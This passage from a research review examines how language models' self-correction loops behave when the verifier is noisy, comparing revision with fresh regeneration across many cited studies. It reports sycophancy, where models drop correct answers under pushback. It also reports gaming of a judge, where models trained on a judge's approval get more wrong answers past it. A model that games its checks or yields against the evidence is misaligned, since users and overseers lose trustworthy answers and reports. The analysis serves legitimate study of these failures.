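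An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model starts at 64% accuracy and may revise each answer up to twice, and each revision repairs 30% of wrong answers and damages 20% of correct ones. With an oracle verifier, it would reach 82.4%. At ε = 0.2, it would reach 74.1% if the flip were drawn once per question and 74.8% if it were drawn anew at each check. The results are close because drawing the flip once damages more correct answers but also preserves more repairs. With a damage rate of 50%, the gap would grow to about two points.

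The missing detail is therefore unlikely to explain a sharp decline by itself, but it does affect the shape of the curve. If the simulation draws flips once per question, accuracy falls linearly with the flip rate, however many iterations a method uses. If it draws new flips at each iteration, the decline is not linear, and the simple break-even formula no longer applies to Reflexion.

### The old answer, the memory or the number of tries?

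RM-Regen differs from Reflexion in at least three ways. It discards the earlier answer, it has a library of worked corrections, and it tries again only once. The noise experiment changes all of these at once.

Without noise, Reflexion's average on Llama rose from 70.46% with two iterations to 75.48% with five. With a noisy verifier, more iterations would also create more opportunities for harm, so the steepness of Reflexion's plotted curve depends on the number of iterations, which the description omits.

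Fresh attempts without the memory helped less. In one comparison, the researchers sampled several answers to each question and had an oracle pick a correct one if there was one. On Llama, this scored 69.08% with three samples and 71.33% with ten, well below the 75.85% that RM-Regen reached with one guided regeneration. The samples were probably quite similar, because the researchers used a low temperature of 0.3. Even so, discarding the old answer evidently does not explain RM-Regen's high starting point.

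The memory does not have to come from a stronger model. On GSM-Hard, RM-Regen scored 39.0% when Llama acted as its own teacher and 41.0% when GPT-5-mini was the teacher, compared with 31.8% for the baseline. On a puzzle about whether a flipped coin ends up heads, the scores were 74.5%, 85.75% and 65.75%, in the same order. But even a weak teacher is given the correct solutions to the training questions, and Reflexion has no similar library.

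The best evidence on discarding the old answer is an ablation in which GPT-3.5 judged its own answers on GSM-Hard. The model scored 64.0% when it regenerated its answer with the retrieved memory, and 53.6% when it revised its earlier answer with the same kind of memory and verification. Because both conditions included memory, the 10.4-point gap is a fairer estimate of the effect of keeping the old answer than the gap between RM-Regen and Reflexion.

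This result covers one older model on one benchmark. Replacing the retrieved examples with a fixed set lowered the score almost as much, to 54.6%, so the choice of examples mattered about as much as the choice between rectifying and regenerating. The ablation also doesn't show whether rectification repaired fewer wrong answers or damaged more correct ones. Only damage would make rectification's line steeper without lowering its oracle score. If the first answers were the same in both conditions, damage could explain the whole gap only if rectification had ruined 62 of the 223 correct answers, compared with 10 for regeneration. Failed repairs therefore probably account for some of the gap.

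Running rectification with the memory, and regeneration without it, across the full range of noise would settle the question. Li and colleagues did neither.

Reflexion and RM-Regen also differ in what they tell the model about the verdict. Reflexion tells the model that its answer was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, this reveals the correct answer if the verdict is right, and Reflexion's score on StrategyQA rose from the baseline of 69.25% to 90.25% after five iterations. A false rejection points the model just as clearly to the wrong answer. RM-Regen uses the verdict to decide whether to try again, but its regeneration prompt, as described, doesn't include the verdict, so a false rejection doesn't push the model toward the other option. About 800 of the 2,700 questions had yes-or-no answers, enough to make Reflexion's average noticeably more sensitive to noise.

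### Other experiments that add noise to the verdict

Two years earlier, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) ran a similar simulation in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short programs for GSM8K problems. An oracle scored each attempt, and the researchers inverted each score independently with a set probability. They compared re-ranking, which samples several answers and returns the highest-scoring one, with iterative correction, which revises the highest-scoring answer for up to ten rounds.

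With a perfect oracle, iterative correction beat re-ranking, which uses separate samples, by 76.0% to 71.0% on Spider, a set of database questions, and by 32.7% to 27.0% on the harder Bird set. On GSM8K the difference was not significant even with the oracle. At lower verifier accuracies the two methods were usually indistinguishable. Iterative correction therefore lost its advantage as soon as the verifier became unreliable, which is consistent with a steeper decline than re-ranking's, but it did not generally fall far below re-ranking.

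On the database tasks, all the methods needed a verifier about 80% accurate to beat a single greedy answer. That is a break-even noise of roughly 0.2, far lower than the 0.6 reconstructed for RM-Regen, so a break-even rate measured for one kind of correction loop can't be applied to another. Part of the reason for the gap is that these methods choose among several candidates, and each wrong candidate is another chance for a false acceptance. If one of five candidates is correct and 20% of verdicts are reversed, picking the highest score, with ties broken at random, finds the correct one only about 55% of the time.

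Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, added noise to the location of a mistake. They tested Google's PaLM 2 on five reasoning tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. The simulated verifier gave the true location of the first mistake a set share of the time and a random wrong location otherwise. The model kept the steps before that location and regenerated the rest, a method between reflection and full regeneration.

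For most tasks, the share of wrong answers repaired exceeded the share of correct answers damaged once the verifier was right 60–70% of the time. That is a break-even point only for a model that starts at 50% accuracy. Given the true locations of the mistakes on the shuffled-objects task, the method repaired 43.92% of wrong answers and damaged 6.67% of correct ones. Tyen and colleagues calculated that these rates would raise one model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower another's from 99% to 92.8%. The method damaged some correct answers even with perfect information because a solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer.

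Wrong locations mainly reduced repairs. On word sorting, the repair rate fell from 23.53% with true locations to 11.76% with random ones, while the damage rate rose from 11.11% to 15.56%. The damage figures are imprecise because the task had only 45 correct answers, so the rise amounts to only two answers. On the longest task, closing nested brackets, random locations led to a repair rate of 5.16% and a damage rate of 15.91%. At those rates, the method would help only a model that started below about 25% accuracy.

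### What equal and independent flips leave out

Flip noise has a single setting, so it always makes false acceptances and false rejections equally common. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) varied the two error rates separately with Llama-3.1-8B. Their method returns a problem to the queue for a fresh attempt if the verifier rejects the answer, and sets the problem aside once the verifier accepts one. They counted a problem as solved only if the accepted answer was correct.

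| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Solved after one attempt per problem | Solved after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 63.7% | 88.4% |
| 2% | 2% | 62.3% | 86.8% |
| 2% | 10% | 57.3% | 86.5% |
| 8% | 8% | 58.9% | 81.5% |

These results are for the Python problems in HumanEval, and attempt counts are averages across the whole set. Raising false rejections from 2% to 10% lowered accuracy by five points at first but by almost nothing by the fifth attempt, because the model could solve the problem again. False acceptances did lasting harm because the system never returned to a problem after accepting an answer. In the one-round example with a strong model and a high damage rate, by contrast, false rejections did more harm. A plot of accuracy against a single noise rate cannot show which type of error caused a loss.

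Real verifiers can make one kind of error much more often than the other. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a Llama verifier rejected about 61% of correct answers on GSM8K and accepted about 36% of wrong ones. It was only slightly more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one (a discrimination of 0.03), which is close to a coin toss. But a simulated coin toss would have rejected only about half of the correct answers. The simulation would therefore be too optimistic about a method that damages much of what it revises, because it would send fewer correct answers to be revised.

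With independent flips, the chance that the verifier misjudges an answer also doesn't depend on whether the model would revise that answer badly. When an answer is checked repeatedly, each verdict is independent of the one before. A wrongly rejected answer therefore gets a new chance to pass at each check, but a real model that has misunderstood a question may reject the same correct answer every time.

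## Why does revising an answer usually degrade faster than generating a new one?

The simplest way to replace an answer is to run the same prompt again without including the first attempt. The new answer is then an independent draw from the same distribution, which limits the harm a bad verifier can do. Revision has no such limit, because the new answer depends on the old one and often on the verdict too.

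### Plain regeneration

Suppose a model solves a particular question with probability q on each attempt. The chance that it answers correctly and then wrongly is q(1 − q), and the chance that it answers wrongly and then correctly is the same. A right-then-wrong pair costs an answer only if the verifier falsely rejects the first attempt, which happens at rate r. A wrong-then-right pair gains one only if the verifier catches the error, which happens at rate 1 − a. The expected change on that question is therefore q(1 − q)(1 − a − r), or q(1 − q)·J. If v is the average of q(1 − q) over all the questions, accuracy after one round is

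A = p + v·J

Any verifier with J above zero raises accuracy, even if only slightly. A coin toss has a J of zero and doesn't lower accuracy. The worst possible verifier, which gets every verdict wrong, lowers accuracy by v.

The table shows what happens to 100 invented questions if the model answers all of them twice.

| Questions | Chance of solving each | First answer right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
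|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | | 80 | 8 | 8 |

Here p is 0.8 and v is 0.08. Regeneration corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers (c = 0.4) and spoils 8 of the 80 right ones (d = 0.1). The gentler method in the earlier comparison had the same rates, so accuracy again ranges from 0.88 with an oracle to 0.72 with a verifier that is always wrong. With a verifier that errs 20% of the time in each direction, accuracy is 0.848.

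The damage rate is low because 64 of the 80 right answers are to questions the model never fails, so falsely rejecting one of them only means the model has to answer again. The damage rate d also can't vary independently of the repair rate c, since p·d and (1 − p)·c both equal v. To estimate v, a researcher can ask every question twice, find the share of questions with exactly one right answer, and halve it.

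A model that always picks the most likely next word will normally repeat its first answer, so v is zero and accuracy stays at p whatever the verifier does. A flat line therefore doesn't show that a method is useful, because a method that never changes an answer is unaffected by verifier noise but can't correct mistakes either.

The identity assumes that the verifier errs equally often on easy and hard questions. In the example, only the answers to the 32 uncertain questions can change, so a verifier that guesses on those has an effective J of zero, even if it does well on the other 68.

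### What revision adds

The one-round formula covers revision as well, and rearranging it shows where the two part ways. If B is the accuracy after revising every answer, then

A = p + J·(1 − p)·c + r·(B − p)

With plain regeneration, B equals p and the last term is zero. If revising every answer would lower accuracy, the last term is negative, and the harm from false rejections can outweigh the repairs even when the verifier is informative. For example, a method with the same repair rate of 0.4 but a damage rate of 0.5 would reduce accuracy from 0.8 to 0.48 if it revised every answer. If it revised only the answers rejected by a verifier that errs 20% of the time in each direction, accuracy would still fall, to 0.784. Plain regeneration with the same verifier raises accuracy to 0.848.

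Guidance can also make the last term positive, as RM-Regen's retrieved examples did for Llama, which helped to keep its curve flat.

### How models respond to a false rejection

The most direct way to measure B is to tell a model that its answer is wrong, whether or not it is. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, using an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained to predict the products of chemical reactions. When they neutrally asked the model to review its answer, its final accuracy was 41.1%, almost the same as when it simply answered again (41.3%). When they told it that the answer was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.2 points. The false verdict therefore did much more damage than seeing the old answer.

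Across the three stages of training, the model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers when told they were wrong, and corrected only about 6% of the wrong ones. At 41% accuracy, with 32% of correct answers abandoned and 6% of wrong ones corrected, revision breaks even at a flip noise of about 0.21, compared with 0.5 for plain regeneration. Training made the model more accurate but also more likely to abandon correct answers. Revision lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after the first stage, when accuracy was 28%. By the end of training, even a hint that there might be a problem lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

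*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance when a user pushes back. When their first answer was correct, a Qwen model and a Llama model switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively. When it was wrong, they switched to the correct one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At those rates, challenging every answer would raise accuracy only for a model that started below about 25%.

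The imbalance between damage and repair arises partly because any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, while a change to a wrong answer helps only if the model picks the right one. On four-option questions, a model that switched 42% of the time, whether or not its answer was correct, and chose its new option at random would damage 42% of correct answers and repair 14% of wrong ones. A model could therefore produce rates like these without being able to tell which answers are wrong.

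It is less clear whether the damage comes from the verdict or the accompanying criticism. Invented criticism can mislead a revision, as it did when GPT-3.5 changed Terry's correct yogurt bill. But in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), which tests critiques of a model's reasoning, the cue that the model had "previously evaluated incorrectly" caused the false changes. Critiques without that cue caused none in GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-5.2. Asking "Are you sure?" led GPT-5.2 to abandon 4 of 20 correct answers, while more compliant models abandoned none. With only 20 cases per model, a true rate of 5% would produce a zero more than a third of the time, so these results are weak evidence for ranking the models.

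In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 replays of pushback on eleven frontier models and compared each with an identical conversation that lacked the challenge. One model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. Models that held firm when a user asserted the opposite answer were not generally the ones that held firm when a user only expressed doubt. A damage rate measured with one wording may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in a loop that uses another.

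Their results also show how revision loses the protection that plain regeneration gets from easy questions. The effect of pushback was several times larger on questions where the model was close to undecided, but in the most affected cases, questions on which it was certain still accounted for about half of the total effect. In the 100-question example, pushback would therefore put the 64 safe answers at risk.

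Training a model to resist pushback may not solve the problem. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a correct answer without new evidence from correcting a wrong one when given evidence, and warns that suppressing such unwarranted changes can also weaken warranted corrections. In the formula, this training would lower both the damage rate and the repair rate, which would flatten the line but reduce the gain.

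### The pull of a wrong answer

An earlier answer can also make the model's next attempt worse when the verifier was right to reject it. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven reasoning models on questions given either alone or with a wrong draft solution, which the models were told to check before answering. The table shows accuracy in percent on 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 132 GPQA science questions. The proprietary models answered only the mathematics problems.

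| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, wrong draft | GPQA, no draft | GPQA, wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 66.8 | 49.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 35.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 47.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 47.8 | 27.1 |

The columns without a draft show roughly what regeneration would achieve on these questions, and the columns with a draft show what reflection would achieve after a correct rejection. For GPT-OSS-20B, the wrong draft cut the success rate by almost two thirds. For GPT-5, the effect ranged from a six-point loss to a one-point gain across four sets of competition problems. The researchers took the drafts from three strong open models and kept only questions that those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the size of the effect may differ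 when a model revises its own work.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong and warning them not to copy its answer did not remove the effect on most benchmarks. To see what the models were carrying over, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution is a tree of operations, so the researchers could count the edits needed to turn one into another. They found that the models were reusing a wrong draft's structure as well as its answer. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong.

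Much better feedback helps but does not fully overcome this. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let models retry wrong answers up to ten times, with hints from a second model that could see the correct answer and, where available, the worked solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama models improved quickly over the first two to four retries and then levelled off. On AIME, even the best models remained 15–25 points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the valid feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options that earlier feedback had identified as wrong.

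Jiang and colleagues also had the models produce 25 answers at a raised temperature and discarded any the models had already tried. This improved the results but didn't close the gap. They found no link between a model's confidence in its first answer and its resistance to feedback. They didn't test fresh attempts without the history, so their results can't show how much of the shortfall came from the old answers and how much from questions that were too hard.

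The same experiments show that revision can benefit from detailed feedback on the old answer, which plain regeneration usually can't use because it discards that answer. Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with detailed hints, 26.7 points more than when the feedback indicated only that its answer was wrong.

Anchoring to a wrong answer lowers the repair rate, and therefore the accuracy with an oracle verifier. By itself, anchoring makes accuracy fall more slowly as verifier noise increases, because a method that repairs few errors loses little when the verifier misses one. The steep decline must therefore come from damage to correct answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how one model can show both faults. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more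 confident in an answer when they could see that they had chosen it, which made them reluctant to change. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so the same model can keep a wrong answer in one conversation and abandon a correct one in another.

### The same verdicts, revised or regenerated

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the True Potential of LLMs*, isolated the effect of telling a model that its answer was wrong. They used true labels to identify wrong answers from six small open models. With the same sampling settings, they then either told the model that its answer contained errors and asked for a correct one, or repeated the original question without comment. Repeating the question corrected more answers in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, though sometimes by a single question. On GSM8K, Llama3-3B's accuracy rose from 77.4% to 82.2%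 when it was told about the error and to 85.9% when it was simply asked again. These totals imply repair rates of 21% and 38%. Across the six models, repeating the question repaired between 1.8 and 3.3 times as many wrong GSM8K answers as pointing out the error.

Because the labels were always right, this comparison doesn't measure damage. But for plain regeneration, the oracle result determines the whole line. The 8.5-point gain is v, so on GSM8K Llama3-3B should have a damage rate of about 11%. Its accuracy should return to 77.4% with a random verdict and fall no lower than 68.9% with the worst possible one.

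A further experiment replaced the true labels with GPT-4o's judgement of each answer. For rejected answers, the model was either prompted to find problems and improve its answer, or it generated a new one using a decoder that explores several continuations at once. The table gives the GSM8K results in percent. The last column shows the rearranged formula's prediction, calculated from GPT-4o's error rates, the gain with true labels, and the new decoder's accuracy when it answers every question.

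| Model | First answer | False rejections | False acceptances | Revised | Regenerated | Predicted for regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 20.6 | 34.9 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 26.9 | 31.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 30.3 | 22.3 | 9.6 | 27.6 | 41.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama3-1B | 24.5 | 16.4 | 25.7 | 24.6 | 31.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama3-3B | 77.4 | 13.0 | 15.8 | 75.3 | 83.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.2 | 13.5 | 35.7 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 51.4 |
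| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.7 | 9.5 | 18.1 | 84.3 | 87.9 | 88.5 |

Regeneration raised accuracy for all six models. Revision lowered it for three and raised it by at most 2.4 points for the others, even though GPT-4o was a fairly good judge. The better decoder accounts for some of the difference, but probably not most of it. With true labels, that decoder added one to three points over ordinary regeneration for five of the models and did worse than ordinary regeneration for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

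Regeneration also fell short of the prediction every time, averaging about 70% of the expected gain. The expected gain was calculated as if GPT-4o's mistakes were random. The consistent shortfall suggests that GPT-4o instead tended to miss errors that a new attempt would have fixed, or to reject correct answers that the model was likely to get wrong on a new attempt.

### Revision without a verdict

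The comparison by Tao and colleagues removes the verdict, so it tests whether rereading an answer helps. On their mathematics task, revision did about as well as resampling and B was close to p, but the models' film ratings got worse with revision. People given the same instructions improved on both tasks. The average annotator's accuracy in mathematics rose from 83% to 88%, and the mean squared error of their film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00. However, people had more room to improve on the films, since even their revised ratings were less accurate than the first ratings of four of the five models.

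Tao and colleagues argue that the models fail because rereading an answer cannot reduce uncertainty about the truth without new information from outside. This can't be a general law, because the human annotators had no new information either. Further thought can extract more from a question than a first attempt did, as it evidently did for Claude Haiku 4.5 on SAT problems. Tao and colleagues' own result on TISER, a set of questions about the order of events, also suggests this. Revision raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 53.0% to 54.8%, a significant gain over resampling.

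Some of the harm to the film ratings came from the prompt, which presented the earlier rating as another annotator's and asked the models to agree or disagree. When told instead to revise only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and lost less accuracy, but they still lost some.

On the mathematics task, the models could often tell which answers were doubtful, and they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones. To test whether the models could also fix their wrong answers, the researchers told each model truthfully whether its answer was right. A model that ruled out its rejected answer and guessed among the other three options would succeed 33.3% of the time.

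| Model | Wrong answers repaired after a true rejection (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.4 |
| Mistral Large | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16.8 |

Llama and Mistral did about half as well as guessing. Either they kept their answers after being told they were wrong, or they switched mostly to other wrong answers. Most of their gain from the oracle came from keeping correct answers. Each of the five models kept 97–99.9% of its correct answers when told they were right. No model was told that a correct answer was wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often false rejections make models abandon correct answers.

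Revision did not help newer models on this task either. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. These figures compare revised answers with first answers, not with fresh samples. GPT-5-mini's drop is about the size of the variation between runs.

### Evidence in favour of revising

The strongest results for revision combine it with voting. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight solutions to each mathematics problem, put each through four rounds of rewriting, self-criticism and correction, and took the most common final answer. Compared with a vote over eight unrevised solutions, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 20.5% to 24.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.0% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained more.

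The comparison holds the number of solutions constant but not the amount of computation. Each refined solution takes 13 model calls instead of one, so the refined vote uses 104 calls and the plain vote uses 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give plain voting as many calls. They argue that extra samples mostly repeat the same few lines of reasoning, which would limit the gain from a larger vote, but only a test with equal numbers of calls could show whether refinement is the better use of them.

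The analysis of individual solutions is also consistent with revision doing damage. For some models and rounds, corrections ruined more answers than they repaired, but voting across the attempts made up for these scattered losses. In one triangle problem, the critic objected to a correct answer of 28 degrees by citing a right angle that the problem doesn't mention, and proposed an equation that would have made the angle negative. The corrector didn't use the equation and arrived at 28 again. Another of the eight attempts had the correct answer after three rounds and lost it in the fourth.

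*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) appears to pose a more direct challenge. The researchers told GPT-5 mini and o4-mini after every attempt, for up to 20 rounds, that the answer was incorrect, and found that this could stimulate deeper reasoning. The gain is relative to telling the models every time that they were right.

| Feedback in every round | GPT-5 mini, AIME | o4-mini, AIME | GPT-5 mini, GPQA | o4-mini, GPQA |
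|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 93.3 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Always "correct" | 90.0 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 75.8 |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7 | 83.3 | 79.3 | 72.7 |

Constant rejection beat constant approval on AIME, by ten points for o4-mini. On GPQA, it made no difference for GPT-5 mini and lowered o4-mini's score by about three points. It did worse than the model's own feedback in all four columns. The scores are from the best of the 20 rounds, so they would not reflect a round in which the models abandoned many correct answers.

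Voting recovered some of the loss here too. When Tu and colleagues took a majority vote over the attempts that followed constant rejection, GPT-5 mini reached 82.8% on GPQA, compared with 80.4% for a vote over attempts guided by its own feedback. For o4-mini, voting worked better with its own feedback, reaching 79.5% compared with 77.8% under constant rejection. Constant rejection at least makes a model produce alternatives, and a vote can restore a correct answer that the model dropped in its latest revision.

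## What happens when a noisy loop keeps rewriting the same answer?

Many correction methods run for several rounds, each starting from the previous round's answers. A correct answer that stays correct after one false rejection may become wrong after the next. Wu and colleagues model such loops with four rates: the verifier's false acceptance rate (a) and false rejection rate (r), and revision's repair rate (c) and damage rate (d). If these rates stay the same, applying the one-round formula repeatedly shows where the loop ends up.

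### Where repeated rewriting leads

Suppose that the loop ignores the verdict and rewrites every answer in every round. If accuracy before a round is A, accuracy after it is A(1 − d) + (1 − A)c. It stops changing when the round repairs as many answers as it damages, which happens at

c / (c + d)

Suppose each round corrects a wrong answer with probability c = 0.3 and spoils a correct one with probability d = 0.6. Accuracy then approaches c/(c + d), which is one third. A model that starts at 80% falls to 38% after one round and about 34% after two. A model that starts at 10% rises to 31% and then about 33%. Each round multiplies the distance from the final level by 1 − c − d, here 0.1, so the starting accuracy soon has little effect.

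Yang, Zhang and colleagues had already derived this relation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). They estimated the rates from a single round of asking the model each question again, then predicted its accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. They also gave Llama3-8B sets of first answers that ranged from 0% to 100% correct, and accuracy converged to the same value each time. This would happen even if questions differed greatly in difficulty, because each question would settle at its own level. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that final accuracy doesn't depend on initial accuracy than it is for the formula that predicts final accuracy.

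### Two ways to use the verdict

A loop that uses a verifier can recheck every answer in every round, so the verifier may reject an answer in round two that it accepted in round one. Alternatively, the loop can make each acceptance final.

The table shows both versions for a model that starts at 80%, with c = 0.3, d = 0.6 and a verifier that errs 20% of the time in each direction (a = r = 0.2).

| Round | Rewrite every answer | Recheck every answer | Accepted answers leave |
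|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.338 | 0.721 | 0.788 |
| 3 | 0.334 | 0.702 | 0.813 |
| Eventually | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.851 |

The loops in the last two columns use the same model, verifier and reviser, but one loses 13 points and the other gains five, so the stopping rule matters as much here as the noise does.

When the loop rechecks every answer, the overall repair rate, (1 − a)c, is 0.24 and the overall damage rate, r·d, is 0.12, so accuracy tends to 0.24/0.36, or two thirds. Each check has a 20% chance of rejecting a correct answer, however many checks that answer has already passed. If the verdict is random, accuracy tends to one third, as it does when every answer is rewritten, but more slowly. With an oracle verifier, r is zero and accuracy tends to 100%, provided every wrong answer has some chance of repair.

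When accepted answers leave the loop, the first round does the same damage. The verifier sends back 32% of all answers, half of them correct, and after revision only 35% of the returned answers are correct. But 64% of all answers are correct and have left the loop, so later rounds can't change them. Most of the answers still in the loop are wrong, so further revision has few correct answers to break and many wrong ones to fix.

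In this version, the final accuracy depends on the model's starting accuracy. With the same rates, the loop improves any model that starts below about 89% and worsens any that starts above it. A model that starts at 95% would end at about 91.5%. The remaining errors are all wrong answers that the verifier accepted, which the loop can't revisit.

Rechecking an accepted answer matters only if the verifier can give a different verdict on the same answer. A test suite that gives the same result every time will again accept a program it accepted before, so rechecking does no harm. But a language model sampled at a raised temperature may reject an answer it accepted earlier.

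In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) require the model to identify the first wrong step after rejecting an answer. If it can't find one, the loop ends and the answer stands. Otherwise the model regenerates the solution from that step on, as in the experiments by Tyen and colleagues. This extra check should spare some correct answers, since a false rejection causes a revision only if the model also marks a step as wrong. Across eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, the method gave a net gain even when the models judged their own answers.

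### Rising acceptance and falling accuracy

A deployed system usually can't measure its accuracy, A, but it can measure the share of answers the verifier accepts. That share equals a + J·A, because the verifier accepts a share a of the wrong answers and 1 − r of the correct ones. In the example where the loop rechecks every answer, acceptance falls from 68.0% to 65.1% and then 63.3% as accuracy falls.

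Wu and colleagues warn that acceptance can rise while accuracy falls, either because J is low or because the error rates drift. But a low J can't cause this by itself. As long as J is positive and the error rates stay fixed, acceptance and accuracy move in the same direction on average, although a low J can make the movement too small to notice. For acceptance to rise while accuracy falls, the verifier has to become more lenient. If its false acceptance rate in the example jumps from 20% to 50% before the third check, acceptance rises from 65.1% to 71.6%, even though accuracy has just fallen from 75.2% to 72.1%.

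*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows this kind of drift in models trained to produce answers that a language model judge would approve. The original judge, held fixed, passed 65% of a Qwen3-4B model's wrong answers before training and 89% after one iteration, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. For the 8B model, the rate rose from 44% to 93%. Rewarding true correctness instead did not inflate the judge's scores. A revision loop doesn't retrain the model, but a reviser that sees the verifier's objections could also learn to avoid them without fixing the answer.

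In one test by Wu and colleagues, a revision made a correct answer wrong on 55% of 500 questions. The verifier voted eight times on each answer, and 24% of these damaging revisions won a majority. If the votes had been independent, each with the verifier's average false acceptance rate of 36.4%, only about 12% would have won a majority. The damaged answers may have been unusually convincing, or the verifier may have repeated the same mistake across its votes.

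In one case, the question involved a charge for each 10-minute interval. The model correctly found 15 intervals and a total of $75, but this answer got only four of the eight votes. The revised answer of $40 got six. The researchers had changed "10 minutes" to "17 minutes" in the reviser's copy of the question, so the wrong answer didn't come from an obvious slip by the reviser.

Acceptance can also rise simply because of how a system counts it. If accepted answers leave the loop, the share accepted so far can only grow. In the earlier example it goes from 68% to 81% to 88% over three checks, and it would also grow if the verifier accepted answers at random.

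### What the five-round experiments measured

In their stress setting, Wu and colleagues deliberately changed a number or condition in the reviser's copy of each question, while the verifier and the scoring program used the original. They also raised the temperature for revisions. In the favourable setting, the reviser saw the original question.

In both, the researchers revised every answer for five rounds regardless of the verdict and saved each version with its votes. They could then test different stopping rules on the same answers. They used only small open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families.

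The table compares accuracy after five forced revisions with the accuracy the recursion predicts from the first-round rates. BFCL is a benchmark of calls to software tools.

| Setting | Start | c | d | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 0.740 | 0.423 | 0.020 | 0.943 | 0.875 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 0.700 | 0.320 | 0.786 | 0.289 | 0.116 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B, stress | 0.875 | 0.000 | 0.909 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
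| GSM8K, Mistral-7B, stress | 0.507 | 0.014 | 0.862 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B, stress | 0.803 | 0.051 | 0.938 | 0.052 | 0.057 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.798 | 0.020 | 0.617 | 0.036 | 0.150 |
| BFCL single calls, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.812 | 0.147 | 0.615 | 0.193 | 0.372 |

Qwen2.5-3B made 2% of its correct answers wrong when it saw the right question and 79% when it didn't. A reviser that competently solves the wrong question will turn most correct answers into wrong ones, so the stress results show how well stopping rules work with a very harmful reviser, but not how harmful ordinary revision is. The MATH-500 and BFCL runs aren't labelled as stress tests, and their damage rates of about 62% are harder to attribute to the set-up. On another BFCL task, which had several turns, revision changed so little that accuracy stayed flat.

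The recursion correctly predicts whether accuracy rises or falls in every row, but the level it predicts is often far off. In the favourable setting, the repair rate fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, because the first round had fixed the easy errors and left the harder ones. On MATH-500 and BFCL, accuracy stopped well above the predicted level, probably because the correct answers that survived the first round were less likely to be ruined by a rewrite than the ones already lost.

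Newer models also make most of their repairs early. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* follows GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through up to ten attempts to repair their own programs. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain. A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed, so recovery depended largely on whether the model could do the task at all. In about 38% of the cases that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program at all ten attempts. That share was about 49% when the model could see its full history.

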